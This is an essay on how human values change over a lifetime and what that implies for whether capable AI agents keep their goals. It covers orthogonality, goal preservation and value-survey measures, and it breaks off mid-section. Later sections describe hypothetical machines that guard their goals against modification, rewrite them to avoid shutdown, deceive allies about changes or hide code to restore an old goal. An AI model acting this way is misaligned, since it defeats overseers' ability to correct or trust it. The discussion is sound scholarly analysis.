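# Human value change over a lifetime and what it says about whether minds keep their goals

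## What it means for a final goal to change

The things a person cares about most can change over a lifetime. People lose a religion or find one, move from one political creed to another, or notice at fifty that the ambitions they had at twenty-five have gone. Others hold the same values for decades. Psychologists have tracked such changes with questionnaires since at least the 1960s, and philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have taken up the subject more recently. They want to know whether a capable artificial agent would keep its original goals, and humans are the only highly intelligent agents whose goals anyone has been able to observe for decades. Writers disagree about what the human record implies, partly because it is often hard to tell whether a person's goals have changed at all.

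### One donor, four readings

Suppose Anna, an engineer, starts giving a tenth of her salary at 25 to a charity that hands out malaria nets. She tells her friends that she wants fewer children to die and that it makes no difference to her where they live. At 33 she has a daughter, and at 35 she cancels the donations and does not replace them.

Perhaps Anna's final goals have changed. Ten years ago she cared about the lives of distant children for their own sake; now she cares about them much less, and she cares enormously about her daughter. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) uses parenthood as his example of someone willingly changing their final goals. Someone who decides to have a child may foresee that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children at the time.

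Or she has changed her mind about a factual question. For example, she has read that many of the nets go unused and now thinks she can save more children by taking a badly paid job in vaccine logistics. She still wants what she wanted at 25 but has a new belief about how to get it.

Her wants and her beliefs about charity may also be unchanged. She may need the money for the mortgage, or she may resolve every January to start giving again and never do it. She is embarrassed when asked about it. We would blame her for weak will but not for tight circumstances, but in both cases she still has the old goal, even though she no longer acts on it.

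The remaining possibility is that Anna has found out what she wanted all along. When she was 25, most of her friends were donors, and she cared about their good opinion. Her giving lapsed when she moved to another city, and she concluded that she had wanted their approval. The belief that changed was about herself. Bostrom distinguishes a change in someone's goals from a change in their beliefs about their goals. He writes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

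Anna's cancelled standing order looks the same whether her beliefs, her circumstances or her final goal changed, or she discovered late what she had wanted all along. If she starts donating again after good news about the nets, a belief had stopped her, and if she starts again after a pay rise, her circumstances had. A new goal and a late discovery are much harder to tell apart, because the main evidence is Anna's own account, and what she wants now may colour her memory of what she wanted at 25. A person whose goals had changed might sincerely describe the change as a discovery, and there may be no general test to distinguish the two.

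A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Writers on AI also call it a terminal goal or terminal value. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Anna wanted the standing order for the sake of the nets and the nets for the sake of the children. Unless the discovery reading is right, helping the children was her final goal. That goal changes only on the reading in which she comes to want something else for its own sake. Nobody in the debate denies that instrumental goals change all the time in any agent that learns.

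### Possible combinations and lasting ones

Bostrom's paper also introduces the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A superb planner's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent.

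The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, states the thesis as a claim about which agents are possible: for any given goal, at least one possible agent at every level of intelligence pursues it. A particular architecture may well be unable to hold a particular goal. *General purpose intelligence* defends a slightly narrower version in three steps, each about what can exist or what people could build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies the idea to trained systems, arguing that success in training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare.

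None of this implies that an agent will stay as it is. The persistence claim is the further claim that an agent will keep its final goal as it learns, acts and grows more capable. It needs its own argument, and the usual one is that an agent has a reason now to stop its final goals from changing (goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity). If intelligence is the vertical axis of Bostrom's graph and goals are the horizontal axis, orthogonality is about which points an agent could occupy, and persistence is about whether an agent moves straight up as it becomes more intelligent.

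Bostrom distinguishes whether a mind is possible from whether it would last. He remarks that minds able to modify themselves may face "dynamical constraints". For example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid is possible, but it might not remain intelligent for very long. When he discusses predicting a superintelligent agent's behaviour from its designers' intentions, he has to assume separately that the designers can make it pursue their chosen goal stably.

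Suppose that Anna really did acquire a new final goal. At 25 and at 35 she was about equally clever but wanted different things, so she occupied two points at the same height on the graph. If anything, this slightly supports the thesis that nearly all the points are possible. But it is a counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent keeps its final goals, and many cases like hers would be evidence about how often humans fail to keep theirs. Most of the disagreement is about how much that evidence matters for other kinds of agent.

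To bear on orthogonality, human evidence would have to show, for instance, that people converge on the same final goals as they become more intelligent. Even such evidence would cover only human minds, which Bostrom describes as a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds.

The two claims are not quite as separate as this suggests, because Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent with the goal is possible. In the strong form, the agent also need not be twisted or inefficient, and it has no difficulty pursuing the goal beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. Yudkowsky accepts that it would count against orthogonality if agents had special difficulty ensuring that they kept pursuing any goal other than kindness to all sapient life. He also reports, with the caveat that he may be misquoting, that the alignment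 researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can remain stable when a powerful system reflects on them. An instability that depended on the content of the goal would therefore bear on both claims. Ordinary human drift, which carries people both towards religion and away from it, does not obviously depend on content in this way.

Critics of orthogonality divide along the same line. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, concedes the logical point but argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, selection favours goals pursued through intelligence and keeping options open. This is a claim about which agents will remain. It could be true even if no agent ever changed its goals, since agents with other goals might lose. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks orthogonality directly. It argues that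 perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and that an absolute separation of intelligence from values is highly unrealistic. This is plausible as a description of organisms, but it seems to fall short as a refutation, because the history of one family of minds does not settle what other designs could be like.

How an agent holds its goal also matters. A written goal is an objective that programmers state explicitly in an agent's program and that the agent's planner uses to rank outcomes. The standard formal version is a utility function (a rule that scores every outcome) together with an agent that optimises it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this as a common way to think about goals.

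A learned goal exists only as dispositions that experience or training has formed. It is not stated explicitly inside the agent, so observers have to infer it from behaviour. It can differ from what the trainers rewarded. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) uses the usual term, goal misgeneralisation, for cases where an agent remains capable but pursues something other than its training reward.

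### What psychologists call a value

The phrase "terminal values" has a different meaning in the psychology of values than in this literature. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach brought it into survey research and set out his full scheme in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). His questionnaire has two lists of 18 values, and respondents rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. Terminal values are end states worth attaining, such as a world at peace, salvation or a comfortable life. Instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as honesty, politeness or ambition. *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a 1967 master's thesis by Hollen that Rokeach supervised, already contains these definitions, along with the idea that instrumental values serve terminal ones and that any instrumental value may serve any terminal value.

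Rokeach distinguishes terminal from instrumental values by whether they concern states or conduct, whereas the AI literature distinguishes what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. The two distinctions often classify the same value differently. Honesty is on Rokeach's instrumental list, but it is a final goal for a man who would be honest even if it never did anyone any good. A comfortable life is one of Rokeach's terminal values, but a woman who wants it only to impress her parents wants it as a means. So a survey showing that people's terminal values changed doesn't by itself show that their final goals did.

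Rokeach knew that people can treat one terminal value as a means to another, and his best-known successor, Schwartz, dropped the distinction between terminal and instrumental values. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) reports that his own survey listed the two kinds separately but found no trace of the division in the pattern of answers. It also cites a study in which 166 Israeli teachers gave 16 values virtually the same ratings whether they were phrased as nouns, like terminal values, or as adjectives, like instrumental ones. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles.

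Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and sorts them into four higher-order groups:

| Higher-order group | Basic values and what each aims at |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature); benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) |
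| Conservation | Tradition (respect for inherited customs); conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others); security (safety and stability) |
| Self-enhancement | Power (status and control over people and resources); achievement (personal success by social standards) |

The tenth value, hedonism (pleasure for oneself), belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) counts it under openness.

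The ten values form a circle. Neighbours share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone busy seeking personal success can do less for people who need help. Schwartz tested this arrangement on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most of the samples were schoolteachers or university students. The opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 samples, and the opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94, but only ten samples matched the exact order of all ten values.

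A study that reported only this scheme's four groups might miss the change in Anna. Concern for distant children is universalism and concern for her daughter is mostly benevolence, but both fall under self-transcendence.

In Schwartz's earlier survey, respondents rate 56 values from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) recommends a set of short portraits, which are easier to use in large surveys. One reads, "She thinks it is important that every person in the world be treated equally." Respondents say how much the person described is like them, choosing one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The researcher infers their values from the resemblance they report.

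Items of this kind don't measure whether she wants equal treatment for its own sake. Still, the general wording has an advantage over questions about particular acts or policies, because a single act can serve many values. Schwartz's example is churchgoing, which may express tradition, conformity, security or benevolence. Answers to policy questions also shift with the news. In one widely used four-item test of "materialist" values, replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. Which version produced more of them depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time.

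The portraits can separate some of the four readings of Anna. If she only lost faith in the nets, or ran out of money or resolve, she should still say at 35 that the woman who cares about everyone in the world is very much like her. Her answer should change if she has a new final goal or has realized that her old account of herself was wrong, but the questionnaire cannot distinguish between these two.

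### Two kinds of stability

Researchers who give such questionnaires to the same people twice can assess whether values were stable by measuring rank-order stability or mean-level change, which Mann, DeYoung and Krueger distinguish in *Patterns of cumulative continuity and maturity in personality and well-being*. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their position relative to one another, expressed as a correlation between scores on the two dates. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, illustrates this with the question of whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average score.

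Suppose that four people answer questions about benevolence at 25 and again at 45, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Score at 25 | Score at 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | 5 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 |
| David | 4 | 3 |
| Ewa | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The average is the same at both dates, so mean-level change is zero. But everyone's score has changed, Ben's and Ewa's by three points each, and the group's rank order has exactly reversed. The correlation between scores at the two dates is −1, the lowest possible value. Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that benevolence is fixed by the age of 25.

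It is just as easy to mistake a high correlation for a lack of change. If all four had dropped by one point, the average would have fallen from 3.5 to 2.5, but the correlation would be a perfect 1.0. Asendorpf (1992), in *Beyond stability*, makes the general point that people can change a great deal and still show complete rank-order stability, provided they all change by the same amount in the same direction. The choice of summary has caused disputes. Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach (1989), in *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981*, found dramatic changes in the same four national surveys that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart had judged remarkably stable.

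Neither number quite answers the question about Anna. Whether she has changed depends on how she ranks her own values against each other at the two dates, regardless of how Ben and Carla rank theirs. *Stick to your role!* calls consistency in this ranking ipsative stability, for example whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence.

All these measures also pick up noise. Hollen gave Rokeach's lists to students twice, seven weeks apart, and concluded that their rankings shifted mainly because the scales were unreliable and only slightly because of anything about the students. To allow for such noise, Asendorpf infers real change only when the long-term correlation is lower than short-term retests would lead us to expect. If people's scores on a scale correlate at 0.7 over seven weeks, a correlation of 0.7 over twenty years is no sign that anyone has changed position relative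 to others, while 0.4 would suggest that some people have.

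## The view that human lives show goals do not last

People sometimes give up what they once wanted most, and several writers conclude that intelligent machines will do so too. Their argument has four steps:

1. Humans are the only general intelligences whose behaviour anyone has been able to follow for long.
2. Humans change their final goals, often because they have learned something or thought harder about how to live.
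3. They can do this because they are generally intelligent, not because of some peculiarity of the species.
4. So other generally intelligent agents will probably change their final goals as well.

The conclusion denies the persistence claim but is compatible with orthogonality, at least in its weak form.

### Who argues this

The most modest version of this view comes from an online debate about AI safety research and covers only minds that work much like human ones. Humans plainly have no fixed set of goals, so a machine whose goals never changed would differ from humans in that respect. The argument does not address what a machine with human-level ability but a very different design would do.

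A bolder version of this view is that intelligence itself produces the ability to question one's goals. Its supporters point to people who override drives that evolution gave them, such as ascetics who renounce pleasure and revolutionaries who risk death for a society they have only imagined. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) makes a similar claim about behaviour, arguing that general intelligence requires autonomy and lifelong learning, which inevitably bring a capacity for dangerous behaviour. It concludes that a universally aligned machine is no more realistic than a universally aligned person.

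Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, makes the most developed case for this view. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can choose its own means to a given end. Totschnig, a philosopher, is interested in Kant's stronger sense of autonomy, in which an agent also chooses its own ends. He thinks that humans sometimes have this autonomy, and that we change course "because we arrived at a different outlook on the source of value". He thinks a machine with a general understanding of the world may well do the same. Yet he calls the appeal to human lives inconclusive on its own, because his opponents can answer that people who change course never had a well-defined final goal. He therefore adds an argument about the nature of goals that does not depend on evidence from human lives.

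Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, philosophers at the University of Puget Sound, start from existentialism, a tradition that emphasises making and shaping oneself. According to Blackman's summary in *Existentialist Risk*, they hold that anyone who creates an artificial general intelligence also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values its makers gave it.

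They seem to differ from Totschnig about what happens when someone takes up new values. Totschnig thinks the person has come to understand something. Tubert (2023), in *Existential choices and practical reasoning*, describes existential choices as choices among the outlooks that determine what reasons a person has. She holds that the choice of outlook is nonrational because the reasons depend on the outlook.

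### Whether people change by thinking

Even if Anna, the donor who cancelled her standing order, did acquire a new final goal when her daughter was born, it is doubtful that she acquired it through reflection. IAI's *Choosing the self we want to be* treats parenthood as a problem for people who try to decide by comparing likely consequences, because becoming a parent can transform the person who is deciding. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, lists both giving birth and undergoing violent trauma among the experiences that might transform someone. In one of her examples, the victim of a violent crime comes to see strangers as threats. A beaten dog may do the same, so changes of this kind are poor evidence that general intelligence is involved.

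The argument needs cases in which thinking changed a person's goals. Someone might spend a year reading philosophy, without having a child or living through a disaster, and come to want different things as ends in themselves. Such people probably exist, but counting everyone whose goals changed would not show how many changed them by thinking.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung suggests a more radical reply, that the final goals of humans may be basic biological drives. People don't revise their goals of eating and breathing, so on this reading humans don't change their final goals either. A hunger striker overrides the drive to eat but still gets hungry, so she hasn't lost the drive and isn't a counterexample.

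But if devotion to a child or a cause is only ever a means to satisfying some drive, as this reply holds, then nobody has ever cared about either for its own sake, and Anna's concern for distant children was never a final goal. Most people would not accept so strong a claim about human motivation.

### Whether intelligence is the cause

The weakest premise is that general intelligence causes people's goals to change. Billions of humans share one basic design, so they are close to a single case as evidence about general intelligence. Every human also sleeps, but that does not show that a general intelligence must sleep. Anyone who thinks goal change is different needs to explain how intelligence produces it.

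One of Totschnig's two explanations is that an agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so the goal may shift when the picture does. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which turns the whole universe into them. Totschnig borrows a question about this machine from the philosopher Petersen, who asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. If the machine decided that it doesn't, it would stop long before it had converted the universe.

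Totschnig thinks technical language would not remove the problem. The definition of the metre uses the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second", which depend on physical theories that could turn out to be wrong. An engineer today whose instructions mentioned phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning released, would have to either give up or guess what the writers would have wanted had they known that phlogiston does not exist.

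This fits some human cases, such as a nun who stops believing in God and can no longer make sense of the goal of serving him. It fits Anna badly, because at 35 she understands what it is for a child to die at least as well as she did at 25. Totschnig anticipates the objection that a reinterpreted goal is nominally the same goal. He answers that the machine's behaviour could be so unexpected that the distinction hardly matters in practice. That is a fair point about control, but it does not explain why someone would stop wanting a thing they still understand.

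Totschnig's other explanation is meant to cover such cases. He argues that a machine with general intelligence would know that a goal matters because of some value it is supposed to further, and would adopt only goals that its own values support. He considers whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, and expects the machine to change its original goal in each case.

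Dung grants that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone and would probably be able to reconsider its goals. But this understanding might not give it a motive to change them, since a machine that wants only paper clips can see that a new goal would probably mean fewer paper clips.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist, using the example of a machine that makes paper clips because it values serving humanity. When humanity has enough paper clips, the machine switches to another product. It has changed a goal, but its final goal now looks like serving humanity, which has not changed.

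*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* agrees with Totschnig that knowledge and values are inseparable, but holds that knowledge is "subservient to value". If an agent's values steer what it learns, it is less clear that learning will overturn them.

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, an online essay, argues for a different mechanism, in which people get through upheavals in their worldview because they don't have one fixed set of values. The same person weighs new information differently in the morning, when hungry, or with someone else's voice in mind. Some of these perspectives withstand the upheaval better than others, and the person then merges them. If no other kind of mind could survive such upheavals, any mind able to do pioneering science would have to be open to value drift. That condition is far from certain, because the human brain is only one solution to the problem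 and engineers may find others.

Tubert and Tiehen's version depends heavily on what they mean by intelligence. In a University of Puget Sound announcement, Tiehen said that approaches to AI that focus only on rationality leave out a "non-rational element that is essential to our own human intelligence and agency". If general intelligence includes this element by definition, a generally intelligent machine can reject its values. But Bostrom's worries are about superb planners, which might lack this element.

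People can also be free to reject a value without ever rejecting it. According to the University of Oxford's *Rethinking Existentialism*, even Jean-Paul Sartre, the best-known existentialist, stopped believing that a person's projects last only as long as the person endorses them. He came to think that projects gain inertia and influence over time.

If intelligence causes people to change their final goals, then more intelligent or more reflective people should change theirs more than others do. Totschnig quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2017 that there "may be hints" that the tendency to change goals rises with intelligence, but Totschnig offers no measurements to support this.

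One of Dennis's points suggests the opposite could be true. Every agent has an imperfect model of the world, so an agent that would never knowingly change its goals might still change them by accident. For example, a teenager might join a gang for protection and end up loyal to it. If most goal changes happen this way, people who are better at predicting consequences should have fewer of them.

To test this, researchers could measure ability in a large group of 20-year-olds, follow their values for decades and compare the abler half with the rest. They would have to be careful with the raw correlations, because abler people may simply fill in questionnaires more consistently. Suppose the researchers found these (invented) figures:

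| | Abler half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between values at 20 and at 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation over a few weeks | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Long-term figure divided by short-term figure | 0.63 | 0.83 |

After the rough correction for noise in the bottom row, the abler people appear to have changed position more, although the raw long-term correlations are identical. The researchers would also have to account for how ability affects the lives people lead. For example, abler people are more likely to go to university, where new friends might change their values without much reflection.

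A clear positive result would make the causal premise much more credible for humans. It would support the premise less strongly for machines because, as Dung points out, intelligence and final goals might be linked in humans but independent in AI. More generally, Segerdahl (2022), discussing Totschnig's paper, suspects that participants in this debate assume they should project the right human self-image onto future AI, and he asks whether that aim is meaningful at all.

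### Wandering and improving

Writers often conflate two conclusions about changing goals. The first is that an agent will probably end up with different goals from those it started with. The second is that reflection improves an agent's goals. The four-step argument supports at most the first conclusion, but anyone who finds human change reassuring about AI needs the second. Dung attributes to Müller and Cannon the argument that if humans can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to do so too, and could then recognise that there is more to life than paper clips.

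The fact that a machine's goals change gives no reason to expect them to become good. Suppose that a machine could have any of 1,000 goals and that ten of them would be good for humanity. If it switches once, with every goal equally likely, it has a 1% chance of ending up with a good goal, whatever goal it had before. That is slightly better than keeping a terrible goal, but much worse than keeping a good one.

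Totschnig accepts that humans cannot count on keeping such a machine under control. But he also concludes that nobody needs to worry about machines like Bostrom's paper clip maker. This seems to go further than his argument allows, because a machine that stopped pursuing paper clips might adopt a goal that is just as harmful. The essay on ontological crises is more cautious, saying that dangerous paper clip maximisers would first drift to a "possibly weirdly alien utility function before they eat the universe". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* warns that the goal of making as many copies as possible could take over a truly autonomous AI and turn it into something like an intelligent computer virus.

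The claim that people's goals improve over time, rather than just change, assumes that some goals really are better than others, that reflection tends to reveal which ones, and that an agent who learns this will want the better goals. Dung discusses an argument of this kind by Häggström, which combines moral realism (there are objective moral truths), the assumption that a superintelligence would know those truths, and moral internalism (anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it).

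In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. The share who hold both views may be fairly small, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Dung's main objection is that internalism is only a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Even if internalism is true, a machine could still say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paper clips. An internalist would conclude that the machine had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

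Human history gives mixed support at best to the idea that reflection improves goals. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out that fanatical ideologies typically forbid criticism and treat doubters as evil. Adherents might therefore keep their goals through even a very long period of collective moral reflection, as might malevolent people who endorse their own malevolence.

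People whose values have changed are poor judges of whether they have improved. A man who leaves a church at 30 and a woman who joins the same church at 30 may both say they see things more clearly now, and each is judging by their current values.

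## The view that capable agents will protect their goals

Someone who looks ahead to a possible change in their values can judge it only by the values they already hold, unlike the man who left a church and the woman who joined it, who were looking back. By the values a person holds before a change, most changes look like a loss. The usual argument that capable agents will keep their final goals starts from this fact.

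Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that goal-seeking systems will try to understand and improve themselves, that self-improving systems will turn their goals into explicit utility functions, and that almost all of them will then protect those functions from modification. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People would not normally be said to have a drive to fill in their tax returns, for example, even though most have good reasons to do so.

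Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent its present final goals from changing, because it is more likely to act to achieve them in the future if it still has them. He treats this as one case of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Survival is another case, but Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental. To a program that can copy itself or switch bodies, it matters little which copy survives, as long as some copy still has its goals.

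*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the reasoning with a machine that makes paper clips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. Since it has not switched yet, it would judge each goal by how many paper clips that goal would lead to, so it will probably keep the old one.

Yudkowsky's well-known example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he can see that it would lead him to kill people, and he doesn't want people to die. Telling him that he would feel no regret afterwards wouldn't change his mind.

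The argument covers only the desires by which people judge outcomes, not everything they loosely say they want. A commenter on the online post *To what degree do we have goals* would refuse to press a button that removed a desire for peace on earth, but would happily press one that removed a desire for heroin and would then consider the problem solved. The commenter would only suffer from the desire for heroin, not judge outcomes by it. Someone who is glad to lose a craving is therefore not a counterexample to goal preservation.

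### When guarding a goal is worth the trouble

An agent with a reason to protect its goals need not always protect them. Let p be the probability that a goal will change if the agent does nothing, L the loss from that change by the agent's present standards, and c the loss from preventing it. Protecting the goal is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c.

Suppose Anna, at 25, thinks there is a 30% chance she will stop caring about distant children, and expects that she would give $100,000 less over her life if she did. Her expected loss is $30,000 in donations. If monthly dinners with other donors would keep her committed, and would cost her $6,000 in total that she could otherwise give away, she should go to the dinners. If nothing would work except moving to a city full of donors and taking a job that left her $50,000 less to give, she should stay where she is and accept the risk.

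An agent may leave a goal unprotected because losing it would matter little to the agent (a small L), just as it may when protection costs a lot (a large c). For example, a man who follows a football club for its own sake may be quite likely to lose interest by the time he is 50. If he would pay at most $50 today to prevent a certain loss of interest, removing even a 50% risk is worth only $25 to him, so he won't spend $100 on protecting his enthusiasm.

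| | p | L | p × L | c | Worth guarding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, monthly dinners | 0.3 | $100,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Anna, moving city | 0.3 | $100,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Football fan | 0.5 | $50 | $25 | $100 | No |
| Paper clip machine | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 billion clips | 1 billion clips | 1,000 clips | Yes |

The numbers in the last row are also invented, but they illustrate why writers on AI expect machines to guard their goals more carefully than people do. A machine that could turn a planet into paper clips has a great deal to lose from even a tiny risk of drift. If its goal is written down, it may also be able to protect that goal with little effort, for example by storing several copies and comparing them. People have no such access to their own motives. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) remark in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function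 in Rational Agents* that humans lack the technology to make anything but crude changes to their own brain circuitry.

The rule assumes that the precaution works completely. If the dinners only cut Anna's risk from 30% to 25%, they are worth $5,000 to her and no longer justify the $6,000. The rule also assumes that promoting a goal means raising the amount of it one can expect to achieve. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs some such account of promotion.

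Most people also have many final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues, against the parallel argument about survival, that a step that serves one of an agent's goals may not serve the whole set. The same is true of keeping a goal. Anna may also want an interesting career and a happy marriage for their own sake, and if the dinners got in the way of these, she would have to count that in c. A machine that wants only paper clips has no other final goals to weigh.

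People's goals drift, but this is a weak objection to Omohundro and Bostrom, because people often don't see the change coming, don't mind it much, or can't do anything about it. However, their argument can also be made to fit almost any case, since whenever someone lets a goal go, a defender can say afterwards that the expected loss must have been small. To test the argument on humans, researchers would need people who foresaw a change, expected it to be terrible, and could easily have stopped it. If such people regularly did nothing, that would count against the argument as an account of human beings.

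### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom lists four factors that may lead an agent to change its own final goals on purpose. One is social signalling. If nobody will make a deal with an agent because they expect it to cheat, the agent might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let potential partners verify the change. Another is that others may have preferences about the agent's goals, which the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate. A third is that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion.

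The last factor is the memory and computation that a utility function requires. An agent may do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and processing but ranks outcomes that will almost certainly never arise. Miller and colleagues give the example of a machine that has one goal if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the machine learns the answer, it doesn't need to change its utility function, which already covers both cases, but it might still delete the irrelevant half to save memory.

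In all four cases the agent changes its goals because its present goals favour the change. These cases are exceptions to the prediction that goals last, but they are consistent with the reasoning behind it. Bostrom adds in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goal when its picture of the world changes, so that the goal carries over into the new picture. An engineer with instructions about phlogiston might do this. Totschnig would count the result as a new goal, or close to one, whereas Bostrom describes a change in how the agent represents its goal.

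Bostrom links human drift to people's ignorance of their own values. He adds that people want their beliefs about those values to be able to change as they learn more about themselves, or as they need to present themselves differently. This ignorance makes it risky to lock in a goal. Suppose that Anna at 25 thinks it equally likely that she really cares about distant children or about her friends' approval. If she really cares about the children, guarding the goal is worth the $30,000 calculated above. If she really cares about approval, guarding it commits her to decades of gifts that do little for what she actually wants, which might cost her $40,000. On average she would lose $5,000 by guarding the goal, even if the dinners were free.

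A programmer can remove this particular doubt by writing the goal into the machine's code, at least if the machine can read that code. A machine that learned its goal might be as unsure as Anna is.

Bostrom suggests that a person who decides to have a child may already place final value on becoming someone who cares about another individual for that individual's sake. Or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which they can't have without changing their goals. He adds that human goals can be inconsistent, and that some people might want to alter a few of them to reduce the conflict. None of these people would be in Gandhi's position, because their current goals give them a reason to accept the change.

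### Changing a goal to influence others

Miller and colleagues develop the social exceptions much further. They ask why a machine that would make more paper clips by acting as though it had a different goal doesn't just act that way and keep the goal it has. They answer that other agents may respond to the goal itself. For example, a villain with a brain scanner who says "change what you value or I will destroy everything you care about" will not accept a machine that only acts as though its values have changed.

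They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which a machine would change its own utility function. The machine must expect the change to lead to better results as measured by its old utility function. It must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function.

In the story that opens their paper, programmers are thinking about switching off a paper clip machine because they fear it will turn them into paper clips. They know it would break any promise to look after them as soon as it was safe to do so, so it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paper clips and to the programmers' wishes. Suppose it has a 10% chance of staying on and making a million clips with the old goal, and a 90% chance of staying on and making half a million with the new one. It can then expect 100,000 clips if it keeps its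 goal and 450,000 if it changes it.

An agent can also gain by changing its goals before it bargains. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing. In a stranger case, a paper clip machine that expects to meet enemies alters its goal so that green paper clips will cause it great harm. Its enemies then make green paper clips to hurt it, producing the paper clips it originally wanted.

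Not every change that looks useful would help the agent that makes it. A machine defending a castle might consider making itself unable to lie, so that attackers would believe it when it said the castle was strong. But then its silence when the castle was weak would reveal the weakness. If strength and weakness were equally likely, it would lose the castle half the time, whereas a known liar would always suffer a raid on the surrounding fields and might do better overall.

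These changes still matter for the persistence claim, even though the machine agrees to each one. Miller and colleagues describe how a series of sensible changes can end in disaster. A paper clip machine and a thumbtack machine form an alliance and, to trust each other, both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paper clips and threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth the change, so they agree. The paper clip machine now wants no paper clips to exist, although it agreed to each change based on the goals it had at the time.

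The machine could have protected itself at the start by adding a rule against any later change that was bad by the standard of its original goal. But potential allies have less reason to trust a machine that has kept such a rule. They also have reason to suspect deception, because the machine would serve its old goal even better by convincing them that it had changed when it hadn't. It might even hide a virus near its own code that would restore the old goal later.

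Miller and colleagues expect how much a machine changes its own goal to depend on how powerful it is relative to the other agents around it. They expect a machine that is much more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, and one among a few other powerful agents to make some changes. Under certain conditions, they expect machines in very intense competition to give up almost everything they originally wanted and converge on nearly the same utility function. They present this as a challenge to what they define as a strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment.

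People are never far more powerful than everyone around them, and their behaviour reveals much of what they care about even when they try to hide it. If humans adjust their goals to fit the people they associate with, this is some guide to how machines might change among others of similar power, but a poor guide to a machine with no rivals.

### Present and future utility functions

Gandhi refuses the pill because he judges his future by what he wants today. If he judged it by how pleased he would be after taking the pill, he might take it. Everitt and colleagues formalized this distinction and proved that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on which way it judges its future.

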